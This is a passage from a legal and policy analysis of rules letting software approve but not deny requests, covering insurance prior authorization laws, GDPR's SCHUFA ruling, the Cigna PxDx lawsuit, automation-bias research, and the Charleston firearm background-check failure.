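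These rules let the patient challenge the delay but don't ensure that a human examines the request before the deadline. If a request expires in a queue, nobody has made a decision, so a rule about who must make "any decision to deny" may not apply.

### Incomplete requests and services the policy excludes

MACPAC uses the term *administrative denial* for a refusal made because the request is incomplete, the doctor is outside the plan's network, or the plan doesn't cover the service. Only one state reported automating such denials. Its examples were incomplete requests and requests for services that need no prior authorization. The state's system notifies the doctor of the reason and directs them to resubmit.

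A "denial" issued because no authorization is needed does little harm, since the doctor can go ahead. Rejecting an incomplete request delays the patient's treatment, and the patient goes without it if the clinic never resubmits. Explaining what is missing makes the clinic more likely to resubmit. The rejection would be more like a request for documents if the original request stayed open and kept its filing date while the clinic corrected it.

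MACPAC's proposed ban on automated refusals would not affect this state's system, because the commission limited it to determinations of medical necessity. SB 1120 has the same limit, but clerical and medical rejections can be hard to tell apart. A request without the patient's membership number is clerically incomplete. But if software rejects a request for a knee scan as "incomplete" because the file doesn't show six weeks of therapy, it has applied the medical test and found that the patient fails it. That should count as a denial, whatever the notice calls it. Bygrave similarly argued that something called "advice" could still be a decision under the EU's 1995 directive.

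AHCCCS, Arizona's Medicaid agency, classed refusals for lack of information as adverse determinations in a version of its manual that is not in force. The insurer had to give the patient this reason and a chance to supply what was missing. Since December 2020, federal Medicaid rules have not counted a refusal to pay a claim as an adverse determination if the only reason is that the claim is not "clean", for example because it lacks the doctor's identification number or duplicates an earlier claim. This exception makes sense for duplicates, because refusing them deprives nobody of anything they were owed.

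Refusals on grounds of coverage are more serious because resubmitting doesn't help. SB 1120's software provisions apply only to reviews of "covered health care services", so they don't stop software from refusing a service that the policy excludes. But whether a policy covers a service can depend on a clinical judgment. For example, a policy that excludes cosmetic surgery might still cover an operation on drooping eyelids if they block the patient's vision. Texas closed part of this gap by applying its rule to treatments that the insurer considers experimental, which policies often exclude.

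### Approvals that leave someone worse off

An approval can hide a loss from the person who receives it. In Bygrave's example, a borrower who has not yet applied for a loan asks an automated service what she qualifies for. Her bank ignores details that would have earned her a better loan, yet she may well be pleased with the answer. Bygrave concluded that a decision's significance cannot depend only on how the person reacts to it.

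Whether a bank's software has denied a loan applicant anything depends on what its offer is compared with. If she asked for €15,000 and the software offered €10,000, it refused part of her request. If she only asked how much she could borrow, the offer can be compared with the amount the bank's own rules provide on the facts in her file. This is more practical than comparing it with what she would have been offered after a full investigation, because identifying a denial would then require the investigation that automation was meant to avoid. If the file supported €15,000 and the software miscalculated, the €10,000 offer was a partial denial. If the bank never asked about relevant details, the fault lies in its questions, and the better remedy is to make it ask about those details and tell her what the offer was based on.

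When funds or places are limited, approving one person can mean refusing another. Suppose a city has 100 subsidized childcare places and 130 families who qualify. Software approves 100 of them immediately and refers the other 30, whose documents are harder to read, to a reviewer. By the time the reviewer opens the first file, no places remain. The software refused nobody, but it determined which families missed out, including some who may have applied first. This problem wouldn't normally arise with knee scans, because there is no fixed number to use up.

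The city could hold a place for each referred family, in order of application, until the reviewer decides. Or it could let software confirm only that a family qualifies, and allocate the places by lottery or human decision. Otherwise, an approve-only rule favors applicants whose files are easy for software to read.

Approving a building permit can harm someone other than the applicant, such as a neighbor who loses sunlight to a two-story extension. Treating that loss as a denial would rule out most automatic permits, because construction usually affects somebody. But if the neighbor has filed an objection, granting the permit rejects that objection, so a human should decide the case. Software could still approve permits that nobody opposed after proper notice.

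### Refusing something new and taking something away

A withdrawal has to be compared with what someone already holds rather than what they requested, because a patient in rehabilitation or a courier with an account may have no request pending. Medicaid's definition therefore lists the "reduction, suspension, or termination" of an authorized service separately. Notices must tell patients that they have a right to keep their benefits during an appeal, and that they may have to pay for those benefits in some circumstances. In California, an insurer that reviews care already under way may not discontinue it until the insurer has notified the treating provider and that provider has agreed to a suitable care plan.

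A law can also protect only one of these interests. The human-decision rule in the EU's Platform Work Directive protects a courier's existing account but does not mention the rejection of new applicants. A rejection can matter as much as a termination. Bygrave noted that a decision can significantly affect people even when it leaves their situation unchanged, as when an employer tests a group of job applicants and hires none of them.

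Under the federal claims rule for employer benefit plans, also in the eCFR, retroactively canceling someone's disability coverage is an adverse determination even if it affects no particular benefit at the time. The rule makes an exception when the person failed to pay premiums on time.

An authorization that expires has not been withdrawn. If a doctor asked for ten days of care and the insurer approved ten, refusing to extend it past day ten is a refusal of a new request. But an operator that cancels an automatic approval after discovering a mistake takes away something the person already has, so a complete approve-only rule would require a human to make that decision. The law may also limit how long the operator has to act. For plan years beginning in 2027, Indiana generally bars insurers from recovering money on a claim more than 180 days after paying it, unless a court has found fraud.

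### When silence becomes a grant

Without a rule for unanswered requests, software could block a request by referring it to a reviewer who never opens it. Medicaid treats a missed deadline as a denial. Nebraska uses deemed approval, which treats the request as approved.

Suppose a Nebraska doctor submits an ordinary request, the software refers it to a human reviewer, and no one reviews it within seven days. The care is then authorized, although neither the software nor a human has found that it meets the criteria. Under Medicaid's rule, the missed deadline would instead count as a denial, which the patient could appeal. California's statute lets regulators penalize the insurer but does not grant the request.

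Deemed approval, which grants an application if the operator misses the deadline, does not prevent a hurried refusal just before the deadline. It is also weaker if the deadline doesn't start until the file is complete, because the operator can then postpone it by asking for more documents. It is riskier for building permits or scarce places, since the neighbor or the next family in line would suffer for the operator's delay.

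### A definition that covers these cases

The claims rule for employer benefit plans is a good starting point because it covers a denial on any ground, including that the person isn't eligible for the plan. It also covers a failure to provide or pay for a benefit in whole or in part. The rule governs notices and appeals, but a legislature could use similar wording to define which decisions need a human. With additions for the cases above, an operator makes an adverse decision when a person:

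- gets less than they requested in amount, duration, kind or payment or, if they named no amount, less than the operator's rules provide on the facts in the file;
- loses all or part of something they hold before its agreed end;
- has their request closed without a grant, or has no decision by the deadline;
- loses a limited place to a later applicant while waiting for review; or
- has a formal objection rejected.

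A rejection counts as a denial whether the reason is medical, a missing document, a policy exclusion or anything else. The only exceptions are rejections that leave no one worse off, such as rejecting a duplicate claim or a request for care that needs no authorization. Software could still refer a case, ask for a necessary document within the deadline, or let an authorization expire on its agreed date.

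Current statutes let software perform several of these acts. SB 1120 does not apply to refusals on purely clerical or coverage grounds, and MACPAC's proposal would not either. Texas's law also leaves out delay. Medicaid lets patients appeal a reduced payment but does not require a human to make the reduction, and Indiana requires a human only when the reduction is based on medical necessity. None of these health insurance laws addresses limited places or third-party objections, which matter more for public benefits and permits.

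## What counts as a decision by a human

An approve-only rule leaves refusals to a human, but a person can formally make a decision while contributing almost nothing to it. Suppose software refers the knee scan request because it finds no record of physical therapy, and recommends refusal. A physician who works for the insurer must now decide. Her part could take any of four forms, from weakest to strongest:

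- She signs the refusal, perhaps without knowing what the patient asked for.
- She sees the recommendation and has the authority to override it, but doesn't have to look any further.
- She reads the patient's file before she decides.
- She has the right medical expertise, and reaches her own view of the file before she sees the recommendation.

A physician's signature gives the patient someone to hold responsible. The authority to override the software lets her correct a mistake, but only if she notices it. Reading the file gives her a chance to notice, for example, that a therapist's letter describes eight weeks of treatment in words the software didn't recognize. If she reads the file before she sees the software's recommendation, the recommendation can't influence what she looks for.

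### Where the laws fall on this scale

American insurance laws tend to specify who the reviewer must be more precisely than what the reviewer must do. According to KFF, Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity, and bars insurers from relying solely on an "algorithmic automated process". Many insurers also pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review their clinical refusals of prior authorization. As KFF describes them, neither the Illinois law nor the pledge specifies how closely the professional must examine a case.

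Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators have rejected the literal reading, under which any human involvement, however slight, would take a decision outside the article. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes guidance from a group of European data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidance, reviewers should have the competence and authority to change the outcome, and should weigh the software's output against the other information they have.

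The table shows the least that a reviewer must do under several of these rules.

| Rule | What the reviewer must do | Expertise required |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Art. 10(5) | Make the decision | None specified in that article |
| Medicaid managed care | Make the decision | Appropriate to the case |
| Nebraska; Illinois | Make the decision | Physician or clinical peer; clinical peer |
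| GDPR, as regulators read it | Be able to override the software, and weigh other information | Competence to change the outcome |
| Indiana, on downcoding for medical necessity | Review the medical record | None beyond working for the insurer |
| SB 1120 | Consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues |
| Arizona | Review each denial and exercise independent medical judgment | Medical director |
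| Florida HB 527 (not enacted) | Analyze the claim independently of AI, then determine that it is not payable | Authority to deny claims |

No enacted law in the table requires the strongest form. SB 1120 makes a clinician consider the patient's circumstances, but she may read the software's recommendation first. Arizona asks for independent judgment without specifying when the medical director may see what the software recommended. (Canada goes further in this respect by hiding the machine's analysis from its visa officers.)

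### The steps in Florida's HB 527

Florida's House tried to specify what a reviewer must do. The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), known as HB 527, would have covered health maintenance organizations, workers' compensation carriers and most other insurers. It allowed AI to recommend approving or denying a claim. But whenever AI had helped to process a claim, a "qualified human professional" had to take three steps before denying it or reducing the payment:

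1. analyze the facts of the claim and the terms of the policy independently of any AI system;
2. review the accuracy of the system's output; and
3. determine that the claim was not payable under the policy, or that the payment should be lower.

These steps applied only to full or partial denials and reduced payments. A House committee added this limit deliberately, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). The bill would therefore have let algorithms approve claims on their own but not deny or reduce them, and it would have applied to far more than health care.

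The bill's requirements were still weaker than they appear. The professional reviewing a claim needed only the legal authority to adjust or deny it, so a claims adjuster with no medical training could have refused treatment unless another law required a clinician. The bill listed independent analysis first but did not expressly require reviewers to complete it before looking at the software's output. An adjuster could have read the recommendation, checked the file for facts that supported it, and sincerely believed that this analysis was independent.

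The House also narrowed the bill. The version in the staff analysis covered any "algorithm", but the version that passed mentioned only AI and machine learning systems. A human would still have had to make every denial, but an insurer could have argued that its simple if-then program was not AI and that its adjusters could therefore skip the three steps. States and insurers described such rules-based programs to MACPAC more often than any other kind.

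The record-keeping duties might have done more to change insurers' behavior. For each denial, an insurer had to record who made it, the date and time, and the basis for it, including any information from the AI system. If the records showed that one adjuster had issued 500 denials within ten minutes, an inspector would have had strong evidence that the adjuster had not analyzed each claim. The denial letter had to include contact details, a code identifying the professional instead of a name, and a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

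Associated Industries of Florida, a business association, opposed the bill, according to AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026). The House passed it 108 to 0 that day. It died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), and a companion bill died in another Senate committee the same day.

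### When a recommendation is itself a decision

HB 527 treated the software's recommendation as one step toward a human's decision. But in the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that a program's output can itself be a decision.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. OQ went to court after the data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against the company. The German court asked the EU court whether producing the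 score already counted as an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision covered by Article 22. The article applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement, which met the second condition. The court found the third condition met because the bank drew "strongly" on the score, relying on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

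The court's other reason was that a narrower reading would let companies get round the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to applicants who were refused a loan because of it, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how the score had been calculated.

Under the judgment, a recommendation to refuse can itself count as an automated decision. Suppose an insurer in the EU buys recommendations from an outside company, and the insurer's staff refuse 98 of every 100 claims that the software marks for refusal. The recommendation probably plays the determining role, so it would count as an automated decision even though an employee signs each letter. Article 22 would then prohibit it unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

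It is less clear how the ruling applies when the insurer builds its own software. The court stressed that three parties were involved in SCHUFA, and an insurer that owns its software can explain how it works. A court might therefore treat the recommendation as part of the insurer's decision and ask whether the employee's involvement was real. This wouldn't help the insurer if the employee only signed off on the recommendation, since regulators don't accept a token gesture as human involvement.

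The judgment sets no rate of agreement above which a lender or insurer draws "strongly" on an output. Even a high rate could mean either that reviewers defer to the software or that they read the files and the software was right. An operator could tell these apart by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. Suppose the software recommended refusing a set of claims, and reviewers refused 95 percent of those where they saw the recommendation but only 60 percent of those where they didn't. The software would then be making many of the decisions.

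Even a system that can only approve or refer requests could raise the same problem. If reviewers know that the software did not approve a request, and they refuse nearly every request it refers, the referral itself may determine the outcome.

SCHUFA does not bind American courts, but the strict reading of Texas's ban leads to much the same result. Laws that only forbid using an algorithm as the "sole basis" for a denial leave more room for algorithmic recommendations.

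### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known American dispute over this kind of review concerns PxDx, a process used by Cigna, a large health insurer. Patients sued the company in 2023, and their allegations appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to the complaint, PxDx identified claims in which the treatment did not match preset criteria, and Cigna's doctors then denied them in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

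At that rate, all 300,000 reviews would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per file. The figures come from a report that the news organization ProPublica published before the lawsuit, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). No court has yet ruled on whether they are accurate. At this stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true.

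In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients accuse Cigna's physician reviewers of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". They don't claim that the computer acted entirely alone, but if their account is true, the reviewers did little more than sign the denials. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated the federal law on employee benefits. Whether PxDx is an algorithm would matter little under SB 1120, which also covers any "other software tool" and requires a clinician to consider the patient's history, which a doctor could not do in about a second.

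SB 1120 took effect after the lawsuit began, so the patients relied on older rules. They claimed that Cigna owed them benefits, had breached its duty to plan members, and had broken California's unfair competition law. The breach of duty claim relied on plan terms that, they said, promised a medical director would decide medical necessity. The unfair competition claim relied on California's older requirement that a competent, licensed professional make denials based on medical necessity.

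In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not alleged enough facts, but he allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let at least some plaintiffs pursue the other two claims. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributed this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Because Cigna had promised its members this review, the patients could challenge its quality as well as its result.

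Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lost those two claims because they could not show that PxDx had been used on them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and provider, and that these three patients had no such letters. The three plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence. Patients can hardly get such evidence before suing, because the records of how a reviewer reached a decision belong to the insurer. Florida's bill would have required insurers to keep these records and let regulators examine them.

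A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), an agreement between the parties. The two who remain, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, want to represent other patients in a class action. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers have begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The lawyers are sharing this testimony with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

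The parties proposed that the plaintiffs request class status by October 29, 2026, and that the last written arguments on the request be due in March 2027. The trial is currently scheduled for November 30, 2027. A ruling on whether PxDx reviews were genuine is therefore probably more than a year away, and a settlement could prevent one.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Cigna's doctors allegedly had no time to find mistakes, but Green argues that people often miss them even when they look. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, policy documents and other texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasized that humans must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". These groups roughly match the scale from a signature to the power to override to an actual examination of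 the case.

Green concluded that none of the three approaches reliably protects people. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion helps only if reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and most of the research he reviewed suggests that they can't. The texts that require "meaningful" review don't define it precisely.

The main psychological problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. People overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow incorrect advice despite evidence against it. Green cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. He also cites Fussey and Murray (2020), who found that London police officers using live facial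 recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

Explaining a recommendation doesn't necessarily help people judge it. In some of the experiments Green reviewed, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. If an insurer's software drafts a plausible reason for refusing a scan, the physician reviewing the case might be less critical of the refusal.

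People also make mistakes when they override a machine. In several American jurisdictions, judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial and detained them instead. This gives some support to automatic approvals, since a reviewer who never sees a favorable result can't reverse it. But it also suggests that applicants whose cases are referred to a person may face a reviewer harsher than the software.

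Green's second objection is that human oversight can make bad software seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court was concerned about the errors and biases of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. It still allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to use the scores if they may not change any sentences. If they do, their accuracy matters, and a judge's discretion is unlikely to correct their errors.

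Oversight can also shift the blame. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Similarly, a physician who signs refusals may take the blame for the software and workload that the insurer's executives chose.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. An insurer could gather similar evidence by adding cases with recommendations known to be wrong to its reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

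Green's criticism applies less to an approve-only system that gives the reviewer no recommendation. A physician who receives only the knee scan file makes her own decision rather than checking a machine's. Lawmakers might still tolerate poor software because they trust her to correct it. Green's main examples come from policing and the courts, so they don't show how often insurers' physicians accept wrongful refusals.

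One remedy he considers promising is to have people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which supports the strongest form of review on the scale. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and by Green and Chen (2019) found that this can help people make better use of the algorithm. It takes a lot of work because the reviewer has to go through every case, including those the software got right.

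### When people did override bad scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence that experienced workers can catch an algorithm's mistakes under real conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the county's child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 an algorithm gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of its inputs were wrong, so staff sometimes saw a different score from the correct one. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions made through December 2017.

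The system flagged the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Staff investigated 66 percent of flagged reports, but only 57 percent of those that a correct score would not have flagged. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 percent of the others. They didn't know the scores were faulty, so they must have relied on other information.

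Later outcomes also supported the staff's choices. Among investigated reports with scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those that should have scored higher and in 15 percent of the others.

The result has limits. The researchers measured mistakes against the score the algorithm should have produced, which can also be wrong about a child. Staff still investigated most of the reports that the system flagged by mistake, although some may have warranted investigation for other reasons. Because the study examined past decisions, it could not establish why staff did well.

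The researchers suggested several likely reasons. Staff could hear the caller's account and check the county's records directly, which still contained the correct information. They had time to do so and had learned to make these decisions before the algorithm arrived. Few of these conditions would exist in a process like the one alleged at Cigna, where doctors never opened the files. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research that time pressure may increase reliance on automated advice, while having to answer to others reduces it. California requires a refusal to carry the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number, and on that evidence, this might encourage careful review more than Florida's proposed code would.

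### What successful appeals reveal about refusals

Appeals are another way to check refusals for which a human is nominally responsible. In Medicare Advantage, for example, a health professional must review every refusal based on medical necessity. Even if plans reverse most of the refusals that patients appeal, that rate alone can't show that most refusals were wrong or that the professionals hadn't looked properly, because appealed refusals are not a random sample of all refusals.

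Suppose a plan refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the plan reverses 80. Its reversal rate on appeal is 80 percent, but it has reversed only 8 percent of all its refusals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent, because nobody has rechecked the 900 refusals that weren't appealed.

The reversal rate on appeal could overstate or understate how many of the other denials were wrong. Doctors may appeal mainly when they expect to win, so the denials they don't appeal may be better justified than the ones they do. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill, don't know that they can, or pay for the treatment themselves. When appeals are as rare as in Senator Becker's national figures, we could infer almost nothing about the remaining denials even if every appeal succeeded.

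A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. If the clinic left the therapy notes out of its request for a knee scan and supplied them on appeal, the physician may have been right to refuse based on the file she had. The patient still met the criteria, so the denial was wrongful, but the missing notes caused it. Reading the file more closely wouldn't have prevented it, although a call to the clinic might have.

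To measure the accuracy of refusals, a regulator could draw a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed, and give the files to independent clinicians who don't know the original outcome. The clinicians would need to judge each file twice, once as it stood when the reviewer refused and once with any documents that arrived later. Comparing the two judgments would distinguish refusals caused by careless reviews from those caused by incomplete requests. If the insurer also recorded what its software recommended and how long the reviewer had the file open, the regulator could check whether wrongful refusals were more common after hurried reviews.

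## Is a wrongful denial harder to undo than a wrongful approval?

Even careful reviewers will refuse some requests that met the criteria, and software will approve some that didn't. An approve-only rule guards against wrongful denials but tolerates wrongful approvals. One defense of this difference is that wrongful denials are harder to undo. Senator Becker seemed to have this in mind when he warned that wrongful denials by algorithms could lead to serious illness and death. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

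1. A wrongful denial does harm that no later correction can repair.
2. An operator can reverse a wrongful approval or compensate for it.
3. Wrongful denials are rarer when a human decides.
4. Therefore, a human should decide denials, but software may decide approvals.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed, since reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes but miss many. The other two premises are generalizations about harm. They don't have to hold for every request, but if they don't hold for most of the serious mistakes, the rule will assign reviewers to the wrong cases.

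### What it means to undo a mistake

An error is *reversible at a cost* if a later decision can put everyone roughly where they would have been, but correcting it takes time or money. It is *compensable* if nobody can restore what a person lost but money can make up for it. It is *irreversible* if neither correction nor compensation is possible.

If an insurer wrongly refuses a $400 bill and pays it after an appeal, the error is reversible at a cost. A family that misses a week at the beach because its travel authorization came late can't get the week back but might accept a payment instead. If a patient dies for lack of treatment, no payment makes up for it.

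The category can change with time. A refusal of the knee scan is easy to reverse on the day the insurer issues it, but perhaps not after the patient has walked on a torn ligament for three months. An error that someone could reverse also becomes permanent if nobody notices it. A simple formula combines these points:

*expected lasting harm = H × (1 − d × r)*

H is the harm if nobody corrects the error, d is the probability that someone corrects it, and r is the share of the harm that the correction removes. For an irreversible error, r is zero. For the $400 bill, r is close to 1. But if only one patient in ten gets the refusal corrected, d is 0.1 and the average lasting loss is still about $360.

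People who are refused usually know about the refusal and have a reason to contest it, though few do. People who benefit from a wrongful approval have little reason to report it, so an operator may reverse hardly any of its wrongful approvals even if it could reverse nearly all of them.

### Refused care and refused bills

The argument is strongest when a patient needs care soon. *AI-Generated Denials*, a law review article by Ziegler, describes Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the class action against UnitedHealth. According to the complaint, she entered a skilled nursing facility after a life-threatening collapse. On December 28, 2023, ten days into her stay, her insurer refused to pay for more, although she couldn't walk without help or eat solid food. Her doctor had prescribed care until at least January 18. She appealed immediately, and the insurer rejected the appeal a day later.

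Clemens went home on January 3. Three days later she fell and suffered a severe brain bleed, and she spent more than two weeks in the hospital before she could restart her rehabilitation. She also owed more than $16,000 for care that the insurer wouldn't cover.

No court has established these facts. If they are true, the insurer could refund the $16,000 with interest, but it could not undo the brain injury. If the insurer had instead paid until January 18 and later concluded that she hadn't needed the care, it would have lost only the cost of three more weeks of nursing. The case also shows that even a fast appeal doesn't make a denial reversible unless it corrects the mistake before the harm occurs.

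A refused reimbursement is different. Suppose a patient has already paid $400 for physical therapy, and software wrongly refuses to reimburse her. She has had the treatment, so the refusal can't affect her recovery. If the insurer pays her six months later with interest, she ends up about where she would have been. (A patient who missed a rent payment in the meantime might not.)

SB 1120 bars software from making either kind of refusal on grounds of medical necessity. The risk of irreversible harm justifies the ban in a case like Clemens's but does little to justify it for bills that patients have already paid. The batch denials alleged at Cigna would be objectionable even where later payment could have repaired most of the damage.

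### Permits and operations

Some approvals are easy to correct because they expire. Suppose a city's software grants a café a one-year permit for sidewalk tables, although the sidewalk is slightly too narrow. Pedestrians have to squeeze past for up to a year, and then the city can refuse to renew the permit. The café loses what it spent on tables. The expiry date limits the harm even if nobody notices the mistake sooner, as long as the renewal involves a fresh check. Otherwise, the software could keep renewing the permit indefinitely using the same wrong measurement.

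A later check can do the same job as an expiry date, as the border check does for travelers with an ETIAS authorization.

Wrongly approved surgery can't be corrected this way. Suppose an insurer requires patients with back pain to try physical therapy before an operation that fuses part of the spine. Software misreads a patient's file, finds that she has tried therapy, and approves the operation. If therapy would have relieved her pain, no later decision can undo the fusion. Medical necessity rules exist partly to protect patients from unnecessary or harmful care, as Ziegler notes, and an automatic approval can remove that protection.

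If an insurer shares responsibility for what happens when it refuses to pay for treatment, it also shares some responsibility for what happens when it approves. One objection is that the insurer only agreed to pay for an operation that the surgeon recommended and the patient consented to. But an insurer that refuses treatment also only declines to pay, and patients can sometimes find the money elsewhere.

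A wrongful approval usually harms the patient only if her surgeon has recommended the wrong operation and she has agreed to it, whereas a wrongful denial overrides them both. This makes automatic approval safer in medicine than the permanence of surgery alone would suggest. It is safest for something like a knee scan, where an unnecessary approval mainly wastes money.

### How the American firearm background check works

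A wrongly approved gun sale can lead to the deaths of people who had no part in the request. Federal law bars several groups from having guns, including people convicted of felonies and unlawful users of controlled substances. Since 1998, licensed dealers have had to check buyers through the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS). The FBI runs these checks for dealers in most states, and state agencies handle some or all of them in the rest. The FBI processed 11,106,931 firearm transactions in 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022* (2024).

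The ordinary check has five steps:

1. The dealer sends the buyer's name, date of birth and other details to the FBI by phone or online.
2. The FBI searches three databases. They contain people whom government agencies have reported as prohibited from having guns, records such as warrants and protection orders, and criminal histories.
3. If the search finds no matching record, the dealer receives the answer "Proceed". If a record shows that the buyer may not have a gun, the answer is "Denied". If a record needs more research, the answer is "Delayed", and the system automatically places the case in a queue for a human examiner.
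4. The examiner searches the FBI's internal systems and then, if necessary, contacts courts, prosecutors and police.
5. If the FBI hasn't decided within three business days, federal law no longer prevents the dealer from selling the gun, though the dealer may still refuse.

The search typically takes seconds, according to the Department of Justice's proposed regulation *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 and Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2022* (2024). When a dealer phones, an FBI representative runs the search and gives the answer, but she has nothing to judge if the search finds no records.

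This design favors approval in two ways. A buyer with no adverse record gets the gun without an examiner's review, and a buyer whose case is in doubt can get it if the examiner misses the three-day limit. That limit works much like Nebraska's deemed approval of medical care, except that the dealer decides whether to complete the sale. The design isn't strictly approve-only, because a clearly disqualifying record can produce a denial without further research.

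### The Charleston shooting

On Saturday, April 11, 2015, Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol from a dealer in West Columbia, South Carolina. *Sanders v. United States* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, describes the background check that followed.

The search found that police had arrested Roof on a drug charge six weeks earlier. An arrest alone did not bar him from buying a gun. FBI procedures required either a test confirming that he had possessed a controlled substance or his own admission. The system marked the sale as "Delayed", and the FBI told the dealer he could go ahead with the sale on Thursday, April 16, unless he heard otherwise.

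Roof had admitted possessing the drug, according to FBI director James Comey's account in ABC7's news report *FBI*. The examiner needed the police report to find the admission, but the arrest record wrongly listed the Lexington County Sheriff's Office as the arresting agency. The city police in Columbia had made the arrest. The record also listed a felony cocaine charge, when the real charge was misdemeanor possession of Suboxone, a prescription drug.

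On Monday, the examiner found an online court entry that gave the arresting officer's name and the address of the Columbia police headquarters, but not the name of the department. She faxed the sheriff's office and the county prosecutor. The prosecutor never replied. That afternoon, the sheriff's office wrote back that the Columbia police would have the report.

The examiner then checked the Lexington County section of her contact list. That section included the police in West Columbia, a separate city, but Columbia's police were under neighboring Richland County, where they have their headquarters. She faxed West Columbia's police, who replied the next morning that they hadn't made the arrest, and the court wrote that after that she "did nothing more".

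The dealer sold Roof the pistol on Thursday. On June 17, he used it to murder nine people at a Bible study in Emanuel AME Church in Charleston. The Fourth Circuit noted that no one disputed that a proper check would have prevented the sale.

The automated part of the check worked as intended, since it found a relevant record and referred the case to a human. The sale resulted from a faulty record, an examiner who missed several clues, and a rule that let the dealer proceed without an answer. One more day would have made no difference unless the examiner had resumed her search. The case is therefore weak evidence against letting software approve buyers with clean records, but stronger evidence against treating a missing answer as approval when a wrongful approval could be fatal.

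The mistake was still reversible for two months. In *Charleston, SC, Mass Shooter Might Have Been Denied a Handgun*, an analysis for Congress, Krouse (2015) explained that the FBI keeps researching a delayed case for up to 90 days. If it finds that the buyer was prohibited, it informs the federal firearms agency, which starts a process to retrieve the gun. Roof's 90 days would have ended around July 11. The shooting happened 62 days after the sale, and the FBI does not appear to have established by then that he was prohibited. In the formula's terms, r was high until June 17, but d was close to zero.

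Better access to information might have raised d. Another FBI database, N-DEx, held incident and arrest reports from across the country. After a review in 2013, the FBI decided not to give its examiners access, partly because the database had returned few useful results.

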